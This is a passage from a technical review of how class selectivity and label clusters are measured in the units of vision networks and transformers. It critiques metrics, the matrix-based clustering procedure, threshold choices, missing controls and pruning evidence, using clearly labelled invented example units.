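Tzach and colleagues write that the mutual information between the label and the output fields is zero for a cluster of ten labels and greatest for a cluster of one. This is correct for the information gained when the filter responds (the second column), but wrong for mutual information in the usual sense. A single-class unit is very informative when it is on, but it is off for 90% of the pictures and then gives almost no information.

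Whether units respond to a single class or to a cluster affects how many units a network needs. To tell ten labels apart without error, it would need nine single-class units, with the tenth label indicated by no unit being active. Five three-class units are enough if they are arranged in a ring, so that five of the labels each activate a different unit and the other five each activate a different pair of neighbouring units. With five-class units, four are enough.

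It also weakens one explanation that Tzach and colleagues give for the accuracy of AVGG-16, which is that its clusters are smaller, averaging 2.5 labels instead of 2.88 in VGG-16. If we treat the filters as on-off units, the smaller clusters raise the information gained when a filter responds from 1.8 to 2.0 bits, but lower the filter's mutual information with the class label from 0.87 to 0.81 bits. Smaller clusters may still help, but not because each filter carries more information on average.

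The information gained from a unit's response is greatest when the unit responds to one label, while mutual information is greatest when it responds to half of the labels, which would be 50 in a network with 100. Neither quantity predicts the size of the clusters that Kanter's group reports, which had three labels in the last stage of EfficientNet-B0.

Mutual information and the selectivity index can also move in opposite directions in real networks. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation lowered class selectivity but raised mutual information in the filters of their CIFAR-10 network, as happens in moving from the ship unit to the even trio. They concluded that batch normalisation encourages filters with information about several classes.

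However, mutual information does not show which classes a unit prefers, or whether it prefers a small group. With ten classes, a unit that is on for only three has the same 0.88 bits as one that is on for only the other seven. A unit with a different activation for each class would have the full 3.32 bits without favouring any small cluster.

### Measures that use only the top pictures

Precision among the top pictures is the share of a unit's most activating pictures that belong to the most common class among them. With the top 60 pictures, the ship unit scores 1. The even trio scores about a third, since the pictures that activate it most are a random mixture of three classes. But the graded trio also scores 1, because every automobile activates it slightly more than any ship or dog.

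Precision also depends on how many pictures are included. Leavitt and Morcos used 1,000 for CIFAR-10, the size of a whole class. They point out that a unit active for only ten cats would have a selectivity index of 1 but a precision of 0.11, because the other 990 pictures would not activate it at all. The rare-ship unit would give the same result. The lowest possible precision is one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10, so 0.11 is barely above chance.

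Rafegas and colleagues designed an index that can name several classes. They take the $N$ pictures that activate a unit most, usually 100, and divide each activation by the unit's maximum to get a weight $w_j$. The share of class $c$ is then

$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Let $M$ be the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a chosen fraction of the total. The index is

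$$\gamma = \frac{N-M}{N-1},$$

and the $M$ classes form the list of what the unit prefers. For the even trio, $M$ = 3, and the list would correctly contain automobile, dog and ship.

The score is much less useful than the list. With $N$ = 100, the even trio scores 97/99 = 0.98. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a unit with no preference still scores at least 0.91. On ImageNet, where 100 random pictures come from about 95 classes, it would score only 0.05.

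The chosen fraction also has a large effect. Rafegas and colleagues set it to 1 for their published results, so every stray picture counts, and the ladybird unit with 19 stray pictures scores 0.81. With a fraction of 0.8 and equal weights, ladybirds alone would reach the threshold and the unit would score 1. Changing the fraction doesn't help with the graded trio, because all of its top 100 pictures are automobiles.

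### Measures that rank every picture

Average precision uses the whole dataset. We sort all the pictures from highest to lowest activation and, at each picture of the chosen class, record what share of the pictures up to and including that one belong to the class. The score is the average of these shares. It is high only if the class's pictures come first, with few others mixed in.

The even trio has an average precision of 0.33 for each of its three classes, however many other classes the dataset has. A unit that is active for every ship and for 2,000 pictures scattered over the other nine classes would also score 0.33 for ships, so a low score does not show whether a unit responds to a small cluster of classes or to scattered pictures.

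For the graded trio, average precision is 1 for automobiles, 0.31 for ships and 0.19 for dogs, compared with 0.1 for a unit that responds at random. Reporting only the highest score would make the unit look specialised for automobiles alone. Even the full list of scores understates its response to dogs, because every automobile and ship ranked above a dog counts as an error.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random picture of the class activates the unit more strongly than a random picture of another class, with ties counting as half. For a unit that is equally active for $k$ of $C$ classes, its value for each of those classes is

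$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{k-1}{2(C-1)}.$$

The even trio therefore has an AUC of 0.89 with ten classes and 0.99 with 100. Like the selectivity index, AUC makes a cluster look more like a single class as the number of classes grows.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding convolutional neural networks via discriminant feature analysis*, proposed an alternative to average precision. They fitted one bell curve to a filter's responses to a class and another to its responses to everything else, then measured how much the curves overlap. The second curve fits poorly when the filter responds to a cluster of classes, because the responses to the other classes in the cluster form a second peak.

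Xu and colleagues also measured groups of filters. They found the 200 pictures whose responses came closest to the highest response of every filter in the group, and counted how many belonged to a given class. In an AlexNet-type network, one filter that responds to the tails of cars scored 0.54 for cars. Adding a filter for car windows raised the score to 0.86, and adding a third, for the fronts of cars, raised it to 0.90. They chose filters that worked well for cars, so some improvement was likely. Still, a few filters together can make a class easy to recognise even when none of them is a good detector of it alone, and no single-unit measure can show this.

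### Comparing a class with a group of classes

A more direct approach is to compare how well "ship" and "automobile, dog or ship" describe a unit. This requires a measure that penalises descriptions that are too narrow as well as those that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 measures detect both kinds of error.

The first test randomly removes half of the pictures that a description covers, making the description too narrow. The second adds random pictures until the description covers twice as many, making it too broad. A good measure should give a lower score after either change. To pass, a measure had to do this for more than 90% of units, both in real vision and language networks and in simulations.

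Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, intersection over union, and one version of the area under the precision-recall curve. The usual AUC for a single filter, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse AUC", fell for only 53% of real units when the description became too narrow. Precision among the top pictures, which they call "recall", never fell when the description became too broad, so "any of the ten classes" would get a perfect score as a description of the even trio.

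The usual average precision nearly passed. It did well on real units, but in the simulations its score fell for 89.5% of units when the description became too broad. The version that passed uses the description to predict the unit's activation, rather than the other way round.

Oikarinen and colleagues trace most failures to rare classes. The smaller the share of pictures a description fits, the more the weaker measures depend on the many pictures that neither fit it nor activate the unit. The same effect raises the even trio's AUC from 0.89 to 0.99. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test the class selectivity index, but they did test a similar measure, the plain difference between the two mean activations, which failed when descriptions were too narrow.

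Correlation avoids this problem. For an on-off unit with $k$ equally active classes, the correlation between its activation and membership of just one of those classes is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{C-k}{k(C-1)}}.$$

The even trio's correlation with any one of its classes is 0.51 when there are ten classes in total and 0.57 when there are 100. Its correlation with the whole group of three is 1 in both cases. The graded trio has a correlation of 0.60 with automobiles alone, 0.84 with automobiles and ships together, and 0.99 with all three classes together.

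Finding the best group is also easy. The best group of any size consists of the classes with the highest mean activations, so with ten classes there are only nine groups to try. The table compares the measures on the five units. For correlation, the last row uses the best group.

| Measure | Ship unit | Even trio | Graded trio | Five-class unit | Rare-ship unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index, 10 classes | 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 1 |
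| Selectivity index, 100 classes | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Precision, top 60 pictures | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Rafegas index | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Classes listed by that index | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Average precision, best class | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| AUC, best class | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.505 |
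| Correlation, best single class | 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Correlation, best group | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.09 |

Only correlation identifies both trios as clusters of three and also shows that "ship" is a poor description of the rare-ship unit. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise found that correlation was best at matching units to their known functions. But most of those units were in output layers, and hidden units may behave differently.

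### How much the top pictures leave out

The graded trio is invented, but real units also respond to different things at different strengths. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the pictures that activate it most. They switched off each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation picture. They added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the pictures that activated the unit most.

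| Pictures included, strongest first | Share of effect, all units | Share of effect, last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 pictures) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% (100 pictures) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The 10% of these pictures that activate a last-stage unit most account for less than half of its effect. Each class makes up 0.1% of the pictures, so the top 10% is as many pictures as there are in 100 classes. If the unit affected only one class, and that class activated it most, the top 0.1% would account for the whole effect. Some of the rest may be tiny changes across thousands of pictures, since every change counts whether it helps or harms. But a measure that uses only the top 60 or 100 pictures describes a small part of what a unit does.

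Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit by a weighted list of concepts that predicts its activation across all pictures. Their program adds a concept only if it raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02, and it stops at ten concepts. One ResNet-50 unit responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, which someone looking only at its top pictures would miss.

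For VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the program needed an average of 7.6 concepts to describe each filter in the last convolutional layer when it could choose among the dataset's classes and superclasses. Kanter's group found an average of 7.7 labels per cluster in the same layer of the same architecture. The two averages match partly by coincidence, because a superclass stands for five classes and filters have an average of 1.7 clusters. Even so, a separate group that used neither readout weights nor the single-unit matrix also found that these filters respond to several classes. The lists of concepts are far from complete descriptions, because the activations they predicted had a correlation of 0.51 with the real ones and so accounted for only about a quarter of their variation.

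The lists were shorter for other networks, averaging 4.4 concepts for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and about two or fewer for two vision transformers. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that transformer units tend either to have one clear meaning or to be very hard to interpret, and that both kinds produce short lists. A short list therefore does not show that a unit specialises in one class.

A simpler method that covers all the pictures is to record, for each class, what share of its pictures activate the unit at all. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, did this for a ResNet and a vision transformer that they trained to imitate the internal representations of other networks. The shares were close to zero for most classes and high for only a few. The method suits clusters well, but it does not show how strong the responses are, and it would work badly for units that are faintly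 active for nearly every picture.

### What activates a unit and which labels it supports

All the measures so far except the ablation test describe what activates a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish this from how the unit's activation affects the network's output, and say that an ideal explanation would cover both, perhaps with two different descriptions.

Two invented filters in layer 13 of VGG-16 show how far activations and readout weights can differ. The first responds to three classes, with the same activations as the graded trio, but supports only the ship label, through its one positive readout weight of 0.5. The second responds only to ships, with an activation of 2.0, but supports three labels, with weights of 0.50 to ship, 0.45 to automobile and 0.40 to dog.

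The single-unit matrix used by Tzach and colleagues combines both sides, since each entry in this layer is an average activation multiplied by a weight. For the first filter, the large entries form a column because pictures of automobiles, dogs and ships all raise the field on the ship label. For the second, they form a row because pictures of ships raise the fields on all three labels. The group's rule assigns each filter the same single cluster, containing only ship, and two noise elements, even though the filters do nearly opposite things.

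To have a cluster of three, a filter must therefore respond most strongly to three classes, and its readout weights must support the same three labels. This condition is stricter and more interesting than any that an activation measure can test. However, a filter with a cluster of one may still respond strongly to many classes or support many labels. Publishing each filter's average activations and readout weights separately would remove this ambiguity.

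| Measure | What it describes | Can it reveal a cluster? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | Activation | No | Approaches 1 for small clusters when there are many classes |
| Mutual information | Activation | Not by itself | Does not name the preferred classes |
| Precision among top pictures | Activation | Only if the classes are equally strong | Leaves out weaker responses |
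| Rafegas index | Activation | Yes, through its list of classes | Leaves out weaker responses; its scale depends on the number of classes |
| Average precision | Activation | Partly, if one checks every class | Counts other members of the cluster as errors |
| AUC | Activation | Partly, if one checks every class | Approaches 1 for small clusters when there are many classes |
| Correlation with groups of classes | Activation | Yes | Does not show which labels the unit supports |
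| Weighted list of concepts | Activation | Yes | Predicts only part of the activation |
| Share of each class that activates the unit | Activation | Yes | Does not show the strength of the response |
| Readout weights | Output | Yes, for supported labels | Do not show which pictures activate the unit |
| Ablation, class by class | Output | Yes, for affected classes | Other units may compensate |
| Single-unit matrix | Both | Yes, where both sides agree | Can give the same cluster for very different filters |

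## How much of the cluster structure comes from the measuring procedure?

In layer 13 of VGG-16, every entry of the single-unit matrix is an average activation multiplied by a readout weight. This restricts which cluster patterns can appear, whatever the filter has learned. Some of the published results therefore follow from the procedure, but others could have turned out differently.

### When a filter passes on one number

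A layer-13 filter passes on one non-negative number per picture, and the output units have no constant term. If $a(x)$ is the filter's activation for picture $x$, the field on label $j$ is $w_j\,a(x)$. Averaging over the pictures of label $i$ gives

$$M_{ij} = \mu_i\, w_j ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the filter's mean activation for label $i$. The 100 entries are therefore the products of two lists of ten numbers. Kanter's group doesn't present the matrix this way, but this form and the results below follow from its published definitions.

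This form explains why a layer-13 filter on its own always gives the same label. Tzach and colleagues report this as an observation and call it an apparent obstacle to high accuracy, but it is inevitable when each filter has only one non-negative number.

The form also limits the clusters. Divide each list by its largest value to get $m_i$ and $v_j$, so that the rescaled entry is $m_i v_j$. Suppose that labels $i$ and $j$ both have diagonal entries above the threshold $\theta$. Then

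$$(m_i v_j)(m_j v_i) = (m_i v_i)(m_j v_j) > \theta^2 ,$$

so at least one of the two entries that link $i$ and $j$ is also above $\theta$. If the labels are in different clusters, that entry is a noise element. Two clusters with $p$ and $q$ labels therefore bring at least $pq$ noise elements with them, and a filter of this kind can never have two clean clusters.

In an invented example with four labels, a filter has rescaled mean activations of 1.0 for automobiles, 0.9 for trucks and 0.4 for both cats and dogs. Its rescaled weights are 0.4 to both automobile and truck, 1.0 to cat and 0.9 to dog.

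| True label | Field on automobile | Field on truck | Field on cat | Field on dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| truck | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| cat | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| dog | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the filter has one cluster of automobile and truck and another of cat and dog. The four strongest entries in the matrix, in the upper right, are noise elements. The filter responds mostly to vehicles but mostly supports the pet classes.

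This can happen only because the two lists rank the labels differently. Suppose both lists rank the labels in the same order, with dog below automobile. If dog's diagonal entry is above the threshold, the two entries that link dog with automobile are at least as large, so dog joins automobile's cluster. The same argument works for any pair of labels, so the filter has exactly one cluster.

Finding one cluster per filter in layer 13 therefore shows little more than that the two lists roughly agree. The product form does not determine how many labels the cluster has or how many noise elements surround it.

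### Filters with several numbers

A filter in layer 10 passes on four numbers, one for each quarter of its feature map, and each has its own weights. Its matrix is a sum of four products:

$$M_{ij} = \sum_{p=1}^{4} \mu_i^{(p)} w_j^{(p)} .$$

The filter could now show two clean clusters if, for instance, the first number were active only for vehicles and supported only vehicles, and the second did the same for pets. The clusters would then reflect where in the picture the filter usually responds, and the filter might still detect a single feature.

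The published layer-10 example has clusters of 3, 3, 1 and 1 labels and six noise elements. A filter that passed on only one non-negative number would need at least 22 noise elements to have those clusters. Across the layer, given the published cluster sizes and the average of 3.2 clusters per filter, such filters would average at least 8.4 noise elements, but the real filters average 3.8. The clusters in layer 10 therefore contain structure that the product form cannot explain.

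AVGG-16 is a good test of whether the product form alone causes the single cluster in the last layer, because its last filters pass on 16 numbers each. They still have one cluster. In *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance*, Kanter's group also measured VGG-11, which keeps only the first ten convolutional layers of VGG-16 and one fully connected layer, so layer 10 is its last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-100, layer 10 has 1.5 clusters of 3.0 labels in VGG-11 and 2.6 clusters of 2.0 labels in VGG-16. Being the last convolutional layer seems to favour fewer, larger clusters.

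However, 16 numbers may not give a filter much extra freedom. If a filter's average map has the same shape for every label and differs only in strength, the sum reduces to a product of two lists again. This is plausible in late layers, where each position depends on most of the picture. A singular value decomposition would show how far each matrix is from a single product.

### Negative activations and attention heads

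Negative activations loosen the restriction in another way. Suppose that a unit has a mean activation of 1 for automobiles and trucks and −1 for cats and dogs, and that its weights for these classes have the same values. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so the unit has two clean clusters. A unit cannot have three, because two of them would have activations of the same sign and the earlier argument would apply to that pair.

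The nodes at the end of a transformer block can take negative values, and the readout reduces each node to one number per picture. If the output units have no constant term, these matrices also have the product form. An example from Koresh and colleagues has clusters of 8, 6 and 2 labels. At least two of these clusters must be on the same side of zero, so the matrix must contain at least 12 noise elements.

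Attention heads allow a more gradual comparison, because a head's matrix sums one product per node. Gross and colleagues varied the number of nodes per head in the last block. The last row of the table uses Koresh and colleagues' single-node measurements from the same point in the standard four-head network.

| Nodes per matrix | Clusters per matrix | Noise elements per matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36.5 | 12.5 |
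| 32 | 30.5 | 11.1 |
| 16 | 15.4 | 55.3 |
| 8 | 11.8 | 139.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 137.3 |

The number of clusters falls at every step, as expected if the number of products limits how many separate clusters fit into a matrix. The retrained networks may also have learned different things, so the comparison doesn't test the algebra alone. Still, a count of clusters means little unless we know how many numbers went into the matrix.

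Gross and colleagues also report that a head's matrix is almost identical to the average of its 64 single-node matrices. This is largely because the readout is linear. The head's field is the sum of its nodes' fields, so the matrix and the average can differ only in how the procedure rescales them.

### What the readout layer adds

In a one-number filter's matrix, the frozen network supplies the mean activations and the new readout layer supplies the weights. Training the readout pushes the weights towards agreement with the activations. If the weights start near zero and the classes are equally large, the first step changes the weight to label $j$ in proportion to

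$$\mu_j - \bar\mu ,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the filter's average over all labels. The readout thus begins by supporting the labels whose pictures activate the filter most, in the same order. This would happen even if the layers below had random weights.

Training to the end can produce the same agreement. In neural collapse, the output weights for each class match that class's average activations, apart from an overall scale. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) calls this self-duality. We should therefore expect the two lists to agree in the last layer, and to find a single cluster there.

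A filter needs very little class preference to get a cluster this way. If its mean activation is 1.1 for three CIFAR-10 labels and 0.9 for the other seven, and its weights follow the formula above, only the first three labels have positive weights. Pictures of the other seven activate the filter 82% as strongly, so they also produce strong fields on the first three labels. The result is one cluster of three labels and 21 noise elements.

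The measuring procedure would usually assign a cluster even to a filter with no class information. Such a filter would be equally active for every label, and its readout weights would be random. If we draw ten weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, on average about 3.4 of them exceed 30% of the largest. The next table compares this chance level with the published averages. A filter's "favoured labels" are those in any of its clusters.

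| Labels in the dataset | Favoured labels by chance | Noise elements by chance | Measured layer | Favoured labels | Noise elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | about 21 | VGG-16, layer 2 | 3.0 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 | about 21 | VGG-16, layer 13 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 23 | about 1,700 | VGG-16, layer 13 | 13.1 | 277 |
| 100 | 23 | about 1,700 | EfficientNet-B0, last stage | 3.6 | 31.6 |
| 1,000 | about 170 | about 140,000 | EfficientNet-B0, last stage | 15.4 | 1,058 |

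The best-known result, about three labels out of ten, is therefore close to what an uninformative filter would give. Layer 2 of VGG-16 favours as many labels as layer 13, but the noise is near the chance level in layer 2 and far below it in layer 13. For its noise to be that low, a layer-13 filter must be much less active for most labels outside its cluster. The readout cannot create that difference because the activations are frozen.

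With 100 or 1,000 labels, the clusters are well below the size expected by chance, so their small size is also informative. But the size of the gap depends on assuming a bell curve. If a filter has one or two unusually large weights, fewer labels will pass the threshold even if the filter has no class preference.

Training the readout differently can also change the results. For the 512 hidden units in block 7 of the transformer, Koresh and colleagues report 58 noise elements per unit with a threshold of 0.3, but 79.6 in a later table with a threshold of 0.35. Raising the threshold can only remove entries, so the matrices themselves must have changed. The appendix lists different training settings for the two readouts, including a learning rate fifty times lower for the second. These differences are the most likely cause, since the reported variation between repeated runs is below 0.5%.

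*Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* responds to doubts about counting entries as 0 or 1 by reporting that the correct label still leads when the actual fields are added up. Much of that lead follows from the readout's accuracy, because the fields of all the filters together are the output of the whole readout. If that output is usually correct, its average fields must be largest on the correct labels, whatever the single filters respond to.

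### The choice of threshold

The group uses a threshold of 0.3 in most of its work, and justifies it in the pruning paper as the cut-off between high and low entries in the distribution. If the entries separate into high and low values, any threshold in the gap between them will give the same clusters. But the histograms that Tzach and colleagues published for layer 13 leave out the entries above the threshold, so they cannot show whether there is a gap at 0.3.

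Three invented filters show why this matters. The first has mean activations that fall evenly across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, from 1.0 to 0.1, with no natural boundary. The second is the graded trio from the comparison of measures, with mean activations of 2.0 for automobiles, 1.8 for ships and 1.5 for dogs. The third is the even trio, which is equally active for those three classes. The weights for all three filters follow the formula for the first training step.

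| Threshold | Even slope: labels in cluster / noise | Graded trio: labels in cluster / noise | Even trio: labels in cluster / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 / 19 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 / 11 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 0 |
| 0.98 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

At 0.3, all three filters have one cluster of three labels, although the first, the even slope, has no real group of favourites. It can be recognised by its many noise elements. The real layer-13 filters average only 1.5 noise elements, so most of them cannot resemble it.

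Tzach and colleagues report that thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6 give layer 13 the same single cluster per filter and about the same noise. The single cluster is weak evidence of robustness, because the product form and the readout would produce it at almost any threshold. The stable noise is better evidence. They also say that their results in general depend only slightly on the threshold, but they do not give the cluster sizes at 0.6, where a graded trio would have shrunk to a pair.

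The pruning paper reports similar qualitative results for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. For the fully connected layers of VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, however, it uses a threshold of 0.98, and the average cluster has one label. At 0.6, it finds larger clusters and more noise in these layers. The number of labels a node appears to recognise therefore depends heavily on the threshold, so the single-label clusters are not evidence for single-class units.

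At a threshold of 0.98, the matrix mainly shows whether the same label is at the top of both of a node's lists. In the second fully connected layer, about 1,000 of the 4,096 nodes have no diagonal entry above the threshold. Unless these nodes are never active, their largest entry must be off the diagonal, so the class that activates them most is not the label they support most. If the two lists were unrelated, about 99% of nodes would have this mismatch, instead of about a quarter. The agreement is therefore strong, although training the readout would produce some of it anyway.

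In the transformer, the results are stable over a narrower range of thresholds, from 0.2 to 0.4. At much higher thresholds, the signal-to-noise ratio no longer rises steadily from block to block. Koresh and colleagues explain that noise elements disappear faster than diagonal entries, so the ratio grows without limit while some labels drop out of the clusters. They therefore also calculate a ratio for the label that appears least often, which is highest at a threshold of about 0.3 in block 7 but about 0.15 in block 6, so no single threshold is best for both blocks.

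Gross and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they compared two ways of dividing the labels among heads, one based on whole heads and the other on single nodes. They write that the agreement between the two "depends critically on careful tuning of the threshold".

### Label order, rescaling and averaging

The clustering rule visits the labels in numerical order, and a different order can produce different clusters. Suppose labels 0, 1 and 2 are all linked to one another by above-threshold entries in both directions, and label 3 is linked in the same way only to label 2. Starting from 0, the rule groups 0, 1 and 2 and leaves 3 on its own, with two noise elements. Starting from 3, it pairs 3 with 2 and then 1 with 0, with four noise elements.

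The order is probably the least serious problem. It does not change the total number of favoured labels or the signal that the group calculates from that total. The group tested only one alternative, the reverse order, which left the averages unchanged, but a layer-13 filter whose two lists rank the labels the same way has the same cluster in every order. The order is more likely to matter with 100 or 1,000 labels, where matrices have several clusters and many noise elements.

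Dividing each matrix by its largest entry has a larger effect. For a one-number filter, a label with the same share of the maximum in both lists passes a threshold of 0.3 only if that share exceeds $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 55%. One exceptionally strong label can therefore push others out of the cluster even if the filter's response to them is unchanged. The division also hides which filters are strong. Koresh and colleagues give this as one reason why a head recognises some labels well even though few of its clusters contain them.

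Averaging over pictures hides whether a filter responds moderately to most pictures in a class or strongly to a few. Strong responses to a few pictures are plausible in layer 9 of VGG-11, where 82% of the outputs are zero, according to the pruning paper.

*Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* adds that a field can be positive on average but negative for many images of the label. This can happen in layer 10 of VGG-16, where a filter's four weights to a label may differ in sign, but not in layer 13, where the sign of the field depends only on the weight.

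For transformers, the result also depends on whether a node's output includes what the shortcut connection carries around the layers. With the shortcut included, a node in block 7 favours about 15 labels and has about 417 noise elements. Without it, Koresh and colleagues find about 8 labels and 326 noise elements. The larger figures describe everything that reaches the readout at that node, and the smaller ones are closer to what the block itself contributes. Neither measurement is wrong, but excluding the shortcut reduces the number of favoured labels by almost half.

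### Controls that would separate the network from the procedure

Kanter's group trained three to five copies of most networks, compared training pictures with test pictures in layer 13, and found consistent transformer results with two training algorithms. These checks make it unlikely that the clusters are an accident of one network or one set of pictures, but they cannot rule out an effect of the measuring procedure, because they all use the same one.

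The group does not report three controls that could. The table gives the results to expect for layer 13 of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Control | If the clean clusters come from what the network learned | If they come from the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights in all 13 layers, with a trained readout | Noise near 20 elements per filter | Noise near 1.5 |
| Trained layers, with a readout trained on random labels | Noise near 20 | Noise near 1.5 |
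| Trained layers, with the filters mixed by a random rotation | Much more noise than in the original filters | About the same noise |

Many units would probably still have a cluster of about three labels in all three controls, so the comparison has to be based on the noise.

Even untrained networks can contain units with a class preference, so the result of the first control is not obvious in advance. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* examined 100 randomly initialised networks. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to other pictures. Each unit is one position in a filter's map. At the significance level of 0.001, chance alone would produce at most about 43 such units.

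*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* found category-selective units in trained networks but not in untrained ones. It used a far stricter statistical threshold and confirmed the preferences on a separate set of pictures. Units may therefore have weak preferences before training and develop strong ones only through training. A filter with a weak preference would have a very noisy cluster.

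Simple differences between classes could also mislead this control. For example, pictures of ships and airplanes often have large areas of blue, and a random filter may respond to the colour. To address this, *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* matched the brightness, contrast and object size of its pictures before testing a random AlexNet for selective units. With CIFAR-10, one could instead measure the matrices at the start of training and after each epoch, much as Ranadive and colleagues did for the selectivity index. If learning produces the clean clusters, noise in layer 13 should fall during training.

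The second control has a precedent in language research. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gave each distinct word a random label and trained a readout to predict it. The labels had no linguistic meaning, so only the readout could learn them. The CIFAR-10 version would assign each picture at random to one of ten invented classes and train only the readout. Every filter's average activation would then be nearly equal across the classes, and the matrices should consist of full columns, as in the early layers.

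The rotation would test whether the clusters belong to single filters. If they do, the rotation should make the clusters less distinct, just as it left AlexNet with detectors for far fewer visual concepts. Accuracy need not change, because a linear readout can undo the mixing. The rotated units would also have negative activations, so each could have two clean clusters instead of one. A fair comparison would therefore measure the noise relative to the number of favoured labels.

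## Does the network rely on the clusters?

A filter can have a real cluster that makes no difference to the network's answers. Kanter's group has mainly used pruning to test whether the clusters matter. It removes the connections that should be unimportant if its account is correct and checks whether the network stays accurate.

### Pruning by shared labels

In the readout layer, the group keeps a filter's weight to a label only if the label belongs to one of that filter's clusters. Between two hidden layers, it keeps a connection only if the two units have at least one label in common. For example, a filter with the labels automobile, dog and ship would keep its connection to a filter in the next layer with the labels bird and ship, but lose its connection to one with the labels cat and frog. In a convolutional layer, removing a connection removes the whole 3-by-3 square of weights that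 one filter applies to another's feature map.

The group reasons that input from filters without a common label mostly adds noise. After pruning, it retrains the network for a few epochs with the removed weights fixed at zero.

The rule removes more connections between layers whose filters favour fewer labels. In VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, a filter favours about 2.5 of the 100 labels in layer 9 and about 4.6 in layer 10. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would have no label in common about 89% of the time, and the rule removes 90% of the connections between these layers. Between layers 5 and 6, where filters favour about 11 and 9 labels, it removes only half.

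The table shows the main results, all on CIFAR-100. The first two rows come from *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, the next two from *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance*, and the last two from Koresh and colleagues.

| Connections pruned | Share removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after retraining | Same share removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
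| VGG-16, readout on layer 10 | 95% | 0.752 | 0.752 | no figure |
| EfficientNet-B0, readout | 96% | 0.867 | 0.873 | no figure |
| VGG-11, six layers | 50–95% per layer | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 or 0.68 |
| VGG-16, between two fully connected layers | 99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | no figure |
| Transformer, readout | 94.4% | 0.809 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Transformer, four layers in block 7 | about 80% | 0.809 | 0.809 | no figure |

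The largest reduction is between the two fully connected layers of VGG-16, where the number of weights falls from about 16 million to 167,000, or about 1%. At the threshold of 0.98 used there, each node has a single label, and two random labels out of 100 match 1% of the time. But VGG-11 doesn't have these two layers and is just as accurate, so VGG-16 can presumably do without most of the weights between them, regardless of how the weights to remove are chosen.

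The gain in EfficientNet-B0 is also hard to credit to the clusters, because the group retrained the entire network after pruning its readout. The group acknowledges that different training settings might have raised accuracy without pruning.

The best evidence comes from VGG-11. Pruning by shared labels lowered its accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.758 before any retraining. The group then removed the same share of connections at random from a trained copy. Accuracy fell to 0.01, the same as guessing, and a short period of retraining raised it to 0.61. Removing individual weights at random, instead of whole connections between filters, also lowered accuracy to 0.01, and retraining raised it to 0.68.

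### What beating random removal can show

Random removal is a weak baseline. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026), which compares pruning methods on medical images, includes it only as a lower bound for judging methods that try to identify important weights.

The cluster rule selects partly by weight size, whether or not clusters matter to the network. In the transformer's readout, removing 94.4% of the weights leaves each label connected to about 14 of the 256 nodes. Random removal leaves arbitrary nodes, while the cluster rule leaves nodes whose diagonal entry for the label is large. That entry depends partly on the node's weight to the label. To pass the threshold of 0.4 used here, the weight must be more than 40% as large as the node's largest weight of the same sign.

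A fairer control would keep each node's five or six largest weights, regardless of cluster. If that also gave about 0.77, the clusters would have added nothing.

The rule doesn't use the weights between hidden layers. Units that share a label may still have large weights between them, because training strengthens connections between units that are active for the same pictures. If a stronger response from a filter would reduce the error on ships, training raises the filter's weights from units in the previous layer that are active for ships.

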